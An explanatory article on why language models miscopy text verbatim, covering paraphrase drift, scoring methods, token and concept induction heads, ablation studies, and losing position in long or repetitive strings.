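# Exact Copying and Unintended Paraphrase in Language Models

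## What counts as an exact copy, and in what ways can a copy go wrong?

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. People mostly use such models to get new writing, but much of the work involves exact copying, such as repeating a contract clause word for word or moving an access key from a document into a configuration file. *Verbatim fidelity* is how closely the output matches, character for character, the string that the task called for. Models often copy exactly, but when they don't, the output usually still reads well and may mean almost the same thing as the original, so the error is easy to miss.

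Take this sentence as the source, misspelling included:

> The tenant shall pay £1,250 within 14 days of reciept of the landlord’s notice.

A model asked for an exact copy makes an omission if its answer ends "within 14 days of the landlord’s notice". This may read better than the original, but the 14 days now run from the notice instead of from its arrival. Replacing "shall" with "must" is a near-synonym substitution. This is the plainest case of *paraphrase drift*, which means replacing exact wording with other wording of similar meaning when the task required an exact copy.

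Another answer might correct the spelling to "receipt". Correcting an apparent mistake is welcome in a letter, but it damages a transcript of evidence or a file of misspellings that a programmer keeps for testing a spell-checker. Normalisation replaces characters or formatting with more usual ones, such as a curly apostrophe with a straight one. "The landlord’s written notice" is invention, since nothing in the source requires the notice to be in writing. A payment of £9,250 would also be invention. Any of these is a *silent alteration* if the model does not report the change and no visible error follows.

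A copy can also have every word right but stop in the wrong place. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026), a study of strings with long repeats, counts a copy as exact only if it also ends where the source ends.

### How a model writes

None of this happens with a computer's copy command, which reads bytes in one place and writes the same bytes in another. At no point does the command choose between one byte and an alternative. A language model does nothing but choose. It works in *tokens*, units of text that are often only part of a word, and it writes them one at a time. Its *context* is all the text available to it as it writes, meaning the prompt plus its own output so far. At each step the model turns the context into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one (this is *sampling*), and the chosen token joins the context for the next step. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits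 of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, writes the procedure as a product:

$$P(\text{output}) = p(w_1 \mid c) \cdot p(w_2 \mid c, w_1) \cdot p(w_3 \mid c, w_1, w_2) \cdots$$

Here $c$ is the prompt and $w_1$, $w_2$, $w_3$ are the tokens in the order the model writes them. Each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and the tokens before it. An exact copy needs the right token at every step, and no factor compares the whole output with the source.

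The correct next token usually scores far above the alternatives, because models learn internal components that find the matching place in the context and copy the token that follows it. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked models to reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles and code, along with random strings in the style of security keys. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, they compared the score of the correct source token with that of the highest-scoring alternative. The margin was wide for most correctly copied tokens, while errors clustered where it was close to zero. In one random key, the model wrote "Ipv" where the source had "IPv", because the correct token scored slightly lower, but it copied everything around it correctly. In another case, the model had to extract a whole laboratory procedure but stopped after the first sentence, because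 at that full stop the next source token briefly scored below an alternative. The model also made the opposite error, continuing past the end of the requested passage because the source's next token still scored slightly above the alternatives.

Sampling also adds some chance. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, but in practice the output can still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports running the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The variation came from rounding. A server processes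 many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This slightly changes the results, which can affect the choice between two tokens that are nearly tied in probability. With software that fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical. Copying should produce fewer near ties than an open question like this one, where either phrase is acceptable. But even repeatable output can be an inaccurate copy, because a model that gives "receipt" a higher probability than the "reciept" it was asked to copy will make the same correction every time.

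In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out that training lowers the average error per token, which does not guarantee that any particular long output will be entirely correct. They also suspect that later tuning for helpful, concise answers pushes models towards summarising and restructuring. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

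Nothing in theory prevents perfect copying. Majumdar defines a task's reliability ceiling as $R^* = I(X;Y)/H(Y)$, the share of the uncertainty about the right output $Y$ that the input $X$ removes. A request for an exact copy removes all of this uncertainty if it is clear about where the passage begins and ends, unlike a request for a poem, which leaves much of it. The ceiling for exact copying is therefore 1 by this definition, and models fall short of it because they make errors when writing the copy.

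### Copying and recall

In the cases so far, the source text was in the context. When people ask for text that is not there, such as the opening of a well-known novel, the model has to reproduce wording it learned in training. This is *recall from training*, a different task even when the request looks the same. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, altered the internal states of question-answering models and could switch them between using the context and using what they had learned. Switching a model to copying was easy and worked from several points in the input, while switching it back to recall was more fragile.

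The two fail differently because, in recall, a model may have stored what a passage is about without storing its words. *FictionalQA* (2025) distinguishes these as factual and verbatim memorisation. Without the words, the model can at best paraphrase faithfully, and there is a real risk that it will invent a quotation. Even when the words are stored, the model still has to start reciting them. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, traced the parts of a network that produce memorised text and found that some can both start and continue a recitation, while others can only continue it.

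Models also often recall text nearly exactly, and a test that counts only exact matches misses this. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that Llama 2 70B had a probability of about 0.0007 of producing a passage from *Orlando* exactly and about 0.41 of producing something within five edits of it. The differences were in punctuation.

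A copy is also easier to check than a recalled passage, because anyone who has the source can compare the two immediately, without first having to find the original.

### Scoring a copy

An *exact match* requires two strings to be identical in every character. A *normalised match* ignores a fixed list of differences, such as letter case, spacing or the style of quotation marks. *Edit distance* is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. The faulty copies of the tenant sentence score as follows.

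| Change in the copy | Exact match | Normalised match | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight apostrophe for curly | fail | pass | 1 |
| £9,250 for £1,250 | fail | fail | 1 |
| "receipt" for "reciept" | fail | fail | 2 |
| "must" for "shall" | fail | fail | 5 |
| "written" added | fail | fail | 8 |
| "reciept of" left out | fail | fail | 11 |

The top two rows are the trouble with edit distance. A change of typography and an extra £8,000 are equally far from the source.

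Normalised match separates those two rows, but the result depends on which differences its list ignores. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked quotations that models took from clinical guidelines. Their list covers letter case, quotation marks, dashes, spacing, list bullets and the guidelines' own reference markers. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, quoted exactly 44.8% of the time, and another 23.9% of its quotations matched only after normalisation. For a doctor reading a guideline, the combined 68.7% is probably the fairer figure. But the same list would also accept "Ipv" for "IPv", and a security key with that change no longer works.

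Exact match needs no such list, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. In the benchmark by Zhang, Gao and colleagues, the small model Qwen3-4B scored 68% on scientific articles and under 6% on contracts. After further training on examples of the task, its contract score rose to 90%. The contract task also required the model to pick out the right clauses and place them in a structured data format. The large improvement suggests that these steps caused much of the original failure, and that errors in copying characters caused less of it. Exact matching can also miss errors, depending on how it is applied. Haque and colleagues asked models to write long lists of numbers into program code and checked whether each number appeared somewhere in the output as an exact string. This check catches a single wrong digit but would miss numbers copied in the wrong order.

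Comparing two texts position by position can also mislead, because a single missing word shifts everything after it by one place. Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, met this problem in a task where a model rewrites a meaningless text, replacing certain words by rule and leaving the rest alone. In GPT-4o mini's answers, a line-by-line comparison marked as damaged many words the model was supposed to leave alone, and 74% of those came after the answer had lost its line structure altogether. Kutomanov therefore aligns each answer with the reference first, then counts lost places, wrongly applied rules and needless changes separately.

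That leaves meaning. *Semantic similarity* scores usually come from a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, an embedding, and measure how closely two embeddings agree. They suit a summary or a translation. For a copy they can mislead badly, as with these two clauses:

> The tenant may not sublet the flat.
>
> The tenant may sublet the flat.

Adding "not" after "shall" reverses a sentence's meaning with an edit distance of 4, counting the space, which is less than the distance for changing "shall" to "must". *LexFlip* (2026) compared French legal sentences with versions containing similarly small edits: a dropped negation, "before" swapped with "after", or an amount multiplied by ten. Using BERTScore, a common embedding-based measure, one model gave the altered sentences 0.982, compared with 1.000 for an identical sentence and 0.193 for an unrelated statute. Changing the law's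 meaning therefore lowered the score by only about 2% of the gap between identical and unrelated text. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding "very well" to a long sentence about grant funding lowered its similarity to the original to 0.96, while a negation lowered it only to 0.98.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) argues that the apparent failure of embeddings to register negation is partly an artefact of measurement, because reversed sentences tend to share most of their words with the original, while restatements that keep the meaning share few. In most of its controlled comparisons, reversal moved the embedding more than restatement did. This finding does little to make similarity scores useful for checking copies, because a faulty copy nearly always shares most of its words with the source, and the scores are least useful for such pairs.

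### The arithmetic of length

Suppose each token of a copy has the same small probability $e$ of being wrong, independently of all the others. A copy of $T$ tokens is then perfect with probability

$$(1-e)^T$$

With $e = 0.0001$, or one error per 10,000 tokens, the chance of a perfect copy is about 90% for 1,000 tokens, 37% for 10,000 and under 1% for 50,000. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the length at which a model still succeeds with probability $s$, which is $\ln(s)/\ln(1-e)$. At the same error rate, the chance of a perfect copy falls to 50% at roughly 6,900 tokens. To copy 50,000 tokens perfectly 90% of the time, a model would need an error rate of about two per million tokens.

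These figures show why a model that seems to copy a paragraph perfectly may be unable to copy a whole book accurately. They are not forecasts, because real errors are neither uniform nor independent.

Some tokens are far more likely to be miscopied than others, as the margins in Qwen3-8B showed, and so are some texts. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) reports that accuracy fell with the length of the string and with the number of repeated stretches in it. For a given average error rate, uneven risk raises the share of perfect copies. If half of a set of 10,000-token documents had no risk of error and the other half had $e = 0.0002$, the average would still be 0.0001, but about 57% of the copies would be perfect instead of 37%, and the imperfect copies would contain more errors on average.

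The error rate can also climb as the output grows, which has the opposite effect. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the models made. This effect was largely absent in models that reason at length before answering. The results for lists of numbers suggest that the error rate can rise in copying too, although a running sum is a different task. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b copied 100 numbers perfectly in 99% of runs. At a constant error rate, it would have copied 300 numbers perfectly in about 97% of runs ($0.99^3$). It never did, though a limit on output length may account for some of the failures.

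Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the formula for long outputs in general. They argue that only a small fraction of tokens, around 9% in natural text, depends on distant context, and that most errors in the other tokens, such as a swapped synonym, do no harm later in the output. The paper synthesizes other people's results and reports no new measurements, but its argument is reasonable when a model is writing an essay. It does not apply to copying, where every token must match and a swapped synonym is itself an error.

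The same goes for self-correction, which the formula also leaves out. A model writing an essay can correct a mistake in the next sentence, but in a copy, a later correction leaves the wrong token in place and adds more text that the source does not contain. The model can only fix the error in a draft before the final answer.

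## How does a model copy text, and when does it copy the meaning instead?

*Attention heads* do the copying in a model. A model holds each token of its context as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each with multiple heads. At each position in the text, a head gives a weight to that position and to every earlier one, then adds information from the heavily weighted positions to the current position's vector. Researchers say that the head *attends* to those positions. After the last layer, the vector at the end of the text determines the probability of every possible next token. Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta used in several of the studies below, has 1,024 heads in 32 layers.

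### Copying one token at a time

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) found that models with only two layers learn to copy text in ordinary training, using attention heads that the paper named induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) linked the sudden appearance of these heads during training to a jump in the models' ability to use their context. The name *token induction head* came later, to distinguish them from heads that copy meaning.

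Suppose a file in the context contains the key `7F Q2 mx`, where each of the three pieces is one token, and the model has just written `7F` to begin copying it.

1. In an early layer, a *previous-token head* works at the position of `Q2` in the file. It attends to the position just before and adds a trace of `7F` to the vector at `Q2`. That vector now carries both the token `Q2` and the fact that `7F` came before it.
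2. In a later layer, the induction head works at the end of the text, where the latest token is `7F`. It attends to the earlier position that carries a trace of `7F`, which is the position of `Q2`.
3. The head adds `Q2` to the vector at the end of the text, and this raises the probability of `Q2` as the next token.

The model writes `Q2`, and the same steps then lead to `mx`. The process needs two layers because the vectors at `Q2` and at the second `7F` share no information until the first step supplies it, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains.

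This process doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it works equally well on a random key and on a sentence. But the head has to find the right match, and if `7F` occurs in several places followed by different tokens, it has several candidates.

In practice, many heads contribute to copying, and they copy imperfectly. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary models of 1.7 billion parameters with models of the same size that have a component built for copying. On repeated random sequences, the ordinary models used 13 to 15 induction heads at a length of 128 tokens, and their predictions got worse as the distance between the two occurrences grew. The models with the copying component formed only four induction heads and predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length.

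### Retrieval heads

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) tested whether models could answer a question from one relevant sentence, the "needle", placed somewhere in a long irrelevant text. At each step of the answer, a head scores a hit if the token it attends to most is in the needle and is also the token the model writes. Heads with many hits are called *retrieval heads*. In at least some models, they seem to be largely the same as induction heads. *HeadMem* (2026), which identifies retrieval heads with a different test, gave Llama random sequences shown twice and measured how strongly each head attended to the token it should copy next. The retrieval heads averaged 0.195 and all other heads 0.023. In Qwen2.5, however, the retrieval heads attended to the matching token itself rather than the one after it, so the textbook induction mechanism does not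 describe every model.

Models depend heavily on these retrieval heads for exact recall. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), models had to repeat a five-character passphrase from the context. Recall collapsed when the retrieval heads were switched off, but not when the same number of randomly chosen other heads were. *HeadMem* used a harder test with contexts of 32,000 tokens and found that removing random heads also hurt recall, though less. Llama scored 82.5 intact, 7.1 without its top 64 retrieval heads, and a median of 48.2 across ten trials that each removed a random set of 64 heads. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) reports that the heads that do the copying change from one token to the next, and that other heads cannot replace them at a given token.

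The needle test credits a head only when the token it attends to is identical to the token the model writes. As *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out, it can therefore miss heads that help a model paraphrase. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) instead measures how much each head adds to the answer's score, whatever token it attends to, and finds heads that transform what they read before passing it on. A test for heads that copy a word's meaning must also rule out heads that only copy the exact word.

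### A test for copying whole words

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) devised such a test in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. It uses *activation patching*, which involves running a model on two prompts, saving the output of one component in the first run, and inserting it at the corresponding point in the second. If the second run's prediction changes, the inserted output caused the change.

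The tokenizer splits the word "waxwing" into three tokens, `w`, `ax` and `wing`. The clean prompt is a series of random tokens followed by "waxwing", a line break, the same random tokens again, and a final `w`. A model that copies will continue with `ax`. The corrupted prompt replaces everything before the line break with new random tokens, so the model has nothing to copy.

Feucht and colleagues then took one head's output from the clean run, at the last random token before the final `w`, and inserted it at the same position in the corrupted run. The head's *concept copying score* is the average rise in the probability of the word's second token:

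$$\text{ConceptCopying}(h) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\Big[P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted prompt, head } h \text{ patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted prompt})\Big]$$

Here $C$ is a set of 1,024 names and other multi-token terms, and $c_2$ is the second token of term $c$. The second token matters because a head that moves one token at a time would move only `w`, the next token to copy at the patched position. If the patch also makes `ax` more likely one step later, the head has probably moved information about the whole word.

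The *token copying score* comes from the same procedure with two changes. Random tokens replace "waxwing", because a random string has no meaning for a head to copy, and the score is the rise in the probability of the first random token.

The individual effects are tiny. In Llama-2-7b, the head with the highest concept copying score raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011, about ten times the runner-up's effect. The scores are therefore better for ranking heads than for judging how much a head matters. One control does support the concept copying interpretation. Some heads also raised the probability of the second token of a *random* string, but in every model the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for real words, so the top-ranked heads carry more than a list of arbitrary tokens.

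The study covered four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. In each model the two scores were uncorrelated or negatively correlated, so a head that is good at one job is no more likely to be good at the other. *Concept induction heads*, those with high concept copying scores, were mostly in the early-middle layers, while token induction heads were more scattered and more common in late layers.

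Token heads and concept heads also attend to different places. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", which it reads as `window`, `p` and `ane`, token heads attend to `window`, the next token to copy, while concept heads attend to `ane`. Earlier research found that models gather the meaning of a multi-token word at its last token, so a head that copies meanings should attend there. The division isn't absolute. Llama-2-7b's third-ranked token head attends to both places, and some of OLMo-2-7b's leading concept heads had high token copying scores early in training.

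### What concept heads carry

If concept heads copy meaning and not spelling, the model should be able to express their output in another language. Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b one prompt that asked it to translate the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and another that asked it to translate a different word from Japanese into Chinese. They then replaced the outputs of the top 80 concept heads on the second prompt with those from the first. The model tended to answer with the Chinese word for "child".

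The choice of language comes partly from another kind of head, the *function-vector head*, which carries information about the task the model is performing. Patching the outputs of these heads from one translation prompt into another could change the language of the answer while keeping its meaning. This worked from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, but patching from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one did not produce Italian. The two kinds of head overlap, since the top concept head in both Llama models is also the top function-vector head.

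In a follow-up, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) studied how a single vector holds both kinds of information. They added up the weights of Llama-2-7b's top 80 concept heads to make a filter that keeps what those heads extract from a vector and reduces the rest. They tested it on sums such as Athens − Greece + China, where the nearest word to the result should be Beijing. The nearest word was correct 80% of the time with the filter and 47% without it. A filter made from token heads worked better for sums about a word's form, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. So a word's meaning and its written form are at least partly separable within a vector, and a head can pick up the meaning without the form.

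### Removing each kind of head

*Ablation* means switching off part of a model to find out what it does. Feucht and colleagues switched off a head by replacing its output with its average over 1,024 unrelated documents, so that the numbers stayed in their usual range but no longer depended on the text. They worked down each of the two rankings, switching off more and more heads.

The test was a numbered list of ten words followed by a second list, which the model had to complete by supplying the tenth item. In some prompts the second list held English translations, synonyms or antonyms of the first. In others it repeated the first list exactly, with either English words or nonsense made of random tokens. This was the outcome for Llama-2-7b:

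| Task | Token induction heads removed | Concept induction heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | fails | little change |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | little change | accuracy drops sharply |
| Copying English words | little change | little change |

Removing either set of heads breaks a task that the model can still do without the other set, which is good evidence that it has two ways of copying. The model can still copy an English word such as "windowpane" after losing either set, because it can copy the word token by token or copy the concept and write the usual word for it.

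The separation was less clean in other models. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also damaged the copying of nonsense, which suggests that some heads help copy both meaning and exact tokens. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this. They note that Pythia was trained on the least text of the four models, 0.3 trillion tokens against 2 trillion or more, and suggest that its two routes may not have fully separated. In Llama-2-7b, the split was weaker for words that are a single token, where the next token and the next word are the same.

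The idea of two routes comes from research on reading. Psychologists distinguish a route that turns letters into sounds from one that links familiar written words directly to their meanings. Injury to the first can cause *deep dyslexia*, in which people understand written words but make errors of meaning when they read them aloud. In 1966 John Marshall and Freda Newcombe described a patient who read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school". They later described the reverse condition, *surface dyslexia*, in which people cannot read a word without sounding it out. Llama-2-7b without its token heads resembles a person with deep dyslexia, because it handles meanings but fails on nonsense, which has to be copied piece by piece. Since deep dyslexia results from injury, the comparison is limited in what it can explain about an intact model.

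### The reworded sentence and the reworded code

The list test counts an answer as right if its first token is right. Copying a whole sentence is much harder, because another wording would also fit in many places. Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token induction heads, about 3% of the attention heads in Llama-2-7b, and had the models copy a sentence from Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pale Fire* that had already appeared twice in the prompt.

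The intact Llama-2-7b copied the sentence exactly. The ablated model shortened "reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" to "reread my comments on his lines". Further on, it changed "in many cases" to "many times" and "my poet's fiery orb" to "his fiery orb", and put the phrases in a different order. Its version reads well and is recognisably the same sentence.

Feucht and colleagues call this paraphrasing, but the output also omits the narrator's pleasure. OLMo-2-7b's version keeps the pleasure but has the narrator rereading the poet's lines instead of his own comments on them. Pythia-6.9b invented a statement that he found his comments generally true and agreed with them. When the experimenters removed only 16 of Pythia's heads and gave it more of the sentence's opening, it copied the sentence almost exactly. Removing token heads therefore damages the wording first, but does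 not reliably preserve the meaning.

The second example was a short Python loop that goes through a list called `bar` and adds every element at an even-numbered position to a new list called `foo`. With 32 token heads removed, Llama-3-8b wrote this instead, in the clean version that Feucht and colleagues give on their project page:

```
foo = [bar[i] for i in range(len(bar)) if i % 2 == 0]
```

This is valid Python, and for any ordinary list it builds the same `foo`. However, the loop leaves `i` defined after it finishes and the one-line version doesn't, so a later line that used `i` could break. According to Feucht and colleagues, Llama-3-8b was the only one of the four models whose rewritten code was equivalent to the original. Llama-2-7b also produced a one-line version, but it treats `bar` as a list of lists and uses an `i` that the line never defines, so on its own it would normally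 stop with an error.

These are illustrations, and the study does not report how often ablated models paraphrase. The number 32 was also chosen deliberately, as a "sweet spot" at which the effect appears before the models stop copying altogether. The same ablation had quite different results on word lists. Llama-3-8b copied the words correctly but left out the numbering, Llama-2-7b put the words into new sentences, and OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b failed to copy any of them.

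### Does this explain paraphrase in an intact model?

The ablations show that a concept route exists and that it can produce a fluent rewording when the token route is missing. They don't show that the concept route has taken over whenever a model changes "shall" to "must". An intact model has both routes, and it used them to copy the *Pale Fire* sentence perfectly. Something else must differ when a copy fails, and removing heads by hand cannot identify it.

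To show this properly, a study would have to find a case where an unaltered model swaps a word, measure how much the token heads and the concept heads contributed at that token, and check whether strengthening the token heads brings back the source word. No study seems to have done this yet, in large models or small ones, though several come close in different ways.

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, got inexact copies without removing any heads. They asked Qwen3-8B to repeat a name mentioned in a short prompt, using 100 names in five different prompts. They blocked the other words of the prompt from attending to the name, but the model could still attend to it while writing the answer. Almost half the time, the model then identified the right person in the wrong words, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five prompts, it also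 often gave a different person's name or no name at all. Restoring the blocked links in two of the 36 layers brought back much of the exact copying. Wording is thus more fragile than meaning even when every copying head is in place, and it depends on the words around the passage as well as on the passage itself, although the inexact copying here was again caused by an intervention.

Training can produce a similar split. Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two models of about a billion parameters. They trained one normally and the other without any training signal from tokens that an induction head could have predicted, which made up 31.7% of the text. The second model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower, and it was also worse at repeating ordinary text. But it still learned tasks such as translating words and naming capitals,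 and it formed concept and function-vector heads. This is stronger support for two separate skills than ablation alone can give, because the model learned these tasks even though verbatim copying did not develop properly. It also means that the strength of verbatim copying depends on training, so models could differ in it for reasons unrelated to their general ability. The results only measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the weak copier paraphrased or simply got tokens wrong.

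Only one of these follow-ups traces errors that unaltered models make, and it attributes them to the literal route. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, used short texts in which a technician is "he" and a customer is "she", and the model later has to choose the right pronoun for the technician. A common error is to repeat whichever pronoun came last. The study examined six models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, looking for heads that carry the pairing of person and pronoun and for heads that merely repeat the latest pronoun. In most of the models, the pairing relied on a few heads. Removing 11 of these from the smallest model, OLMo-2-1B, cut its accuracy from 94% to 16%. Repetition was generally spread over many more heads. But in Qwen2.5-7B, removing a single repeating head raised accuracy from 46% to 90%, and accuracy also rose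 in Llama-3.1-8B.

The two routes seem to compete, and the literal one sometimes determines the output when it shouldn't. This makes it plausible, but doesn't confirm, that paraphrase drift happens when the other route determines the output instead. Trinley and colleagues chose their heads with a pronoun test, using 50 examples for each route, rather than with the scores from the dual-route study, so their repeating heads may not be token induction heads in the strict sense.

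Zhang and colleagues measured narrow margins at copying errors in Qwen3-8B, which would fit such a contest. If several heads raise the score of the source token and others raise the score of an alternative, errors should occur where the two are nearly equal. But the margins are calculated from the final scores, so they don't show which heads produced them. One of the errors in that study can also hardly be a case of copying the meaning, because the model wrote "Ipv" for "IPv" while copying a random key, which has no meaning.

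Other causes could produce the same near-ties. Some heads reduce repetition. In the normally trained model of Sahin and colleagues, two of the ten heads that attended most strongly to the correct token lowered its probability. A model may also be performing the wrong task. If function-vector heads can carry the difference between translating into English and translating into Russian, similar heads may carry the difference between repeating a text and rewording it. A model could then paraphrase even when both copying routes work perfectly, and clearer instructions would help more than better copying. No experiment described here tests this explanation. A third possible cause, which does not require concept heads, is the model's expectations about what a text should contain.

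There is some evidence that the heads from the dual-route study are active when nobody intervenes on the model. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) tracked the attention of Llama-2-7b's induction heads, as identified by Feucht and colleagues, while the model read sentences with a repeated phrase. The heads attended strongly to the item about to recur when the wording matched, but not in the control sentences. However, this evidence covers only successful repetition in a model from 2023.

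For the largest models, the evidence on miscopying comes only from their outputs. Kutomanov, reviewing the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, notes that the best frontier model in it, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reproduced 56.03% of contract passages exactly. Nobody has reported which heads were active in the other 44%, or whether the two routes are still separate in a model of that size. Pythia's results suggest that separation depends on how much text a model has trained on, which would make larger models more likely to have it, but four models are too few to establish a trend.

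## Why do models lose their place in long or repetitive strings?

An induction head copies correctly only if it finds the right earlier match for the current text, and in a long string of 0s and 1s almost any short run of digits occurs many times. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* therefore distinguishes two ways of copying:

- In *position-based copying*, the model works out that it is about to write the $k$-th token of the copy and looks up the $k$-th token of the source.
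- In *context-based copying*, the model takes the last few tokens it has written, finds the same few tokens in the source and copies whatever follows them there.

Suppose the source is `0110101110` and the model matches on the last three digits. It has written `011` so far, and the next digit should be 0. But `011` occurs twice in the source, at the start, where a 0 follows, and at digits 6 to 8, where a 1 follows. If the model picks the later match, it writes that 1 and then the 0 after it, which makes `01110`. The last three digits are now `110`, which also occurs twice, at digits 2 to 4 and at the end, so the model either jumps back to digit 5 and continues or stops with half the string missing.

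Matching on more digits makes such mix-ups rarer, but no fixed number is enough for every string. Copying by position avoids them, because the fourth digit is 0 whatever surrounds it, but it is difficult because the model has to work out a new distance between original and copy for every string length. If three tokens separate the source from the copy, each digit of the copy comes 13 places after its original in a 10-digit string and 503 places after it in a 500-digit string.

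### How far context matching can go

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved that context matching can copy very long strings, as long as no sequence of $n$ tokens occurs in them twice. Their proof constructs a two-layer transformer, the attention-based design that nearly all language models use. For a random string of $L$ tokens drawn from $D$ possible ones, the chance that some sequence of $n$ tokens repeats is less than

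$$\frac{L^2}{D^n}$$

A model copying a string can lose its place when the characters it matches on to find its position also appear elsewhere in the string. In a string of 300 random lower-case letters, the chance that any five-letter sequence appears more than once is below 1%. With 300 random binary digits, it takes a sequence of 24 digits to get below 1%. These figures don't apply to text that repeats for a reason, such as a table or a form, where much longer sequences can recur.

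They also trained a model of about 160 million parameters to copy random letters, then tested it on strings in which they had planted one sequence twice. Accuracy held steady when the planted sequence was up to four letters long and began to fall at five. This matched the results of a simple program that always looks up the last five letters. The model had evidently learned to copy by matching context. But the researchers had designed its scheme for representing position with context matching in mind, so other models may learn something different.

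The same paper compares transformers with state-space models, which compress everything they have read into a memory of fixed size. A state-space model cannot reliably copy a random string that contains more information than its memory can hold. The smallest transformer tested (410 million parameters) copied ordinary web text far better than the largest state-space model (2.8 billion). A transformer keeps every token of the source available, so its problem with a long string is finding the right token.

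### Tests on binary strings and lists

*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* tested five leading models in June 2026: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.6 Plus. One task was to copy strings made of two symbols. Some strings were built by starting with a single digit and repeatedly joining two copies of the string with a random digit between them, so that long stretches recur exactly. Others were sequences of a and b in which 95% of the letters were a. The strings ranged from 128 to about 4,000 symbols in five length bands, with 50 strings per band.

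In the other task, which looks more like office work, the model received a comma-separated list of readings from a simulated experiment, such as a swinging pendulum, and had to return the same readings as a Python list. There were 50 lists each of 200, 300, 400 and 500 readings. The readings repeated in a cycle of two to ten values, so a list of 500 might consist of the same five numbers 100 times over. The scoring compared only the sequence of numbers, ignoring spacing.

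All five models failed on a substantial fraction of the inputs, and accuracy fell as the inputs grew longer, often to well below 50%. For the binary strings, the experimenters chose symbols that each model reads as single tokens, writing `000` and `111` for 0 and 1 where necessary, so the failures did not come from models reading several digits as one token. They also allowed at least about twice as much output as the longest string needed, so a correct copy would not have been cut short.

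Longer strings of this kind also contain more repetition, so in a further test the experimenters held the length at 1,000 letters. They filled each string by repeating a random block of 4, 6, 8 or 10 letters, then switched each letter between a and b with probability $p$. A block of $m$ letters stays intact with probability $(1-p)^m$. With blocks of four, switching 2% of the letters leaves about 92% of the blocks intact, and switching 25% leaves about 32%. They tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus on 50 strings for each combination of block length and $p$. For every model and block length, accuracy fell as more blocks stayed intact, so the most regular strings were the hardest to copy.

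*Copying Under Repetition* tested the extreme case, strings of one repeated letter. The model has only one letter to copy, so the whole difficulty is stopping at the right length. The study compared these strings with random letters and with strings made of long runs, at five lengths from 30 to 3,000 characters, with 50 trials of each. The models included GPT-5.5 with reasoning off and at a medium setting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro at low and medium settings. Models that copied random letters almost perfectly sometimes failed badly on the repetitive strings.

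With reasoning off, the open model Qwen3.5 failed in several ways. Asked to copy 300 b's, it wrote 79,984 characters. At about four letters per token, it was probably still writing when it reached the 20,000-token output limit. It stopped early on another string of the same length and returned nothing on a third. Across all lengths, it gave 69 empty answers out of 250 for strings of one repeated letter, 43 out of 250 for strings with long runs, and none for random letters. Losing its place doesn't obviously explain the empty answers, so another fault may also be involved.

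### Lost position in ordinary text

None of these failures is paraphrase drift, because binary digits have no synonyms. When a model loses its place in prose, however, the error can look like editing. If two clauses of a lease both contain "The tenant shall pay", a model that jumps from the first to the second will leave out the text between them, and the result will still read like a lease.

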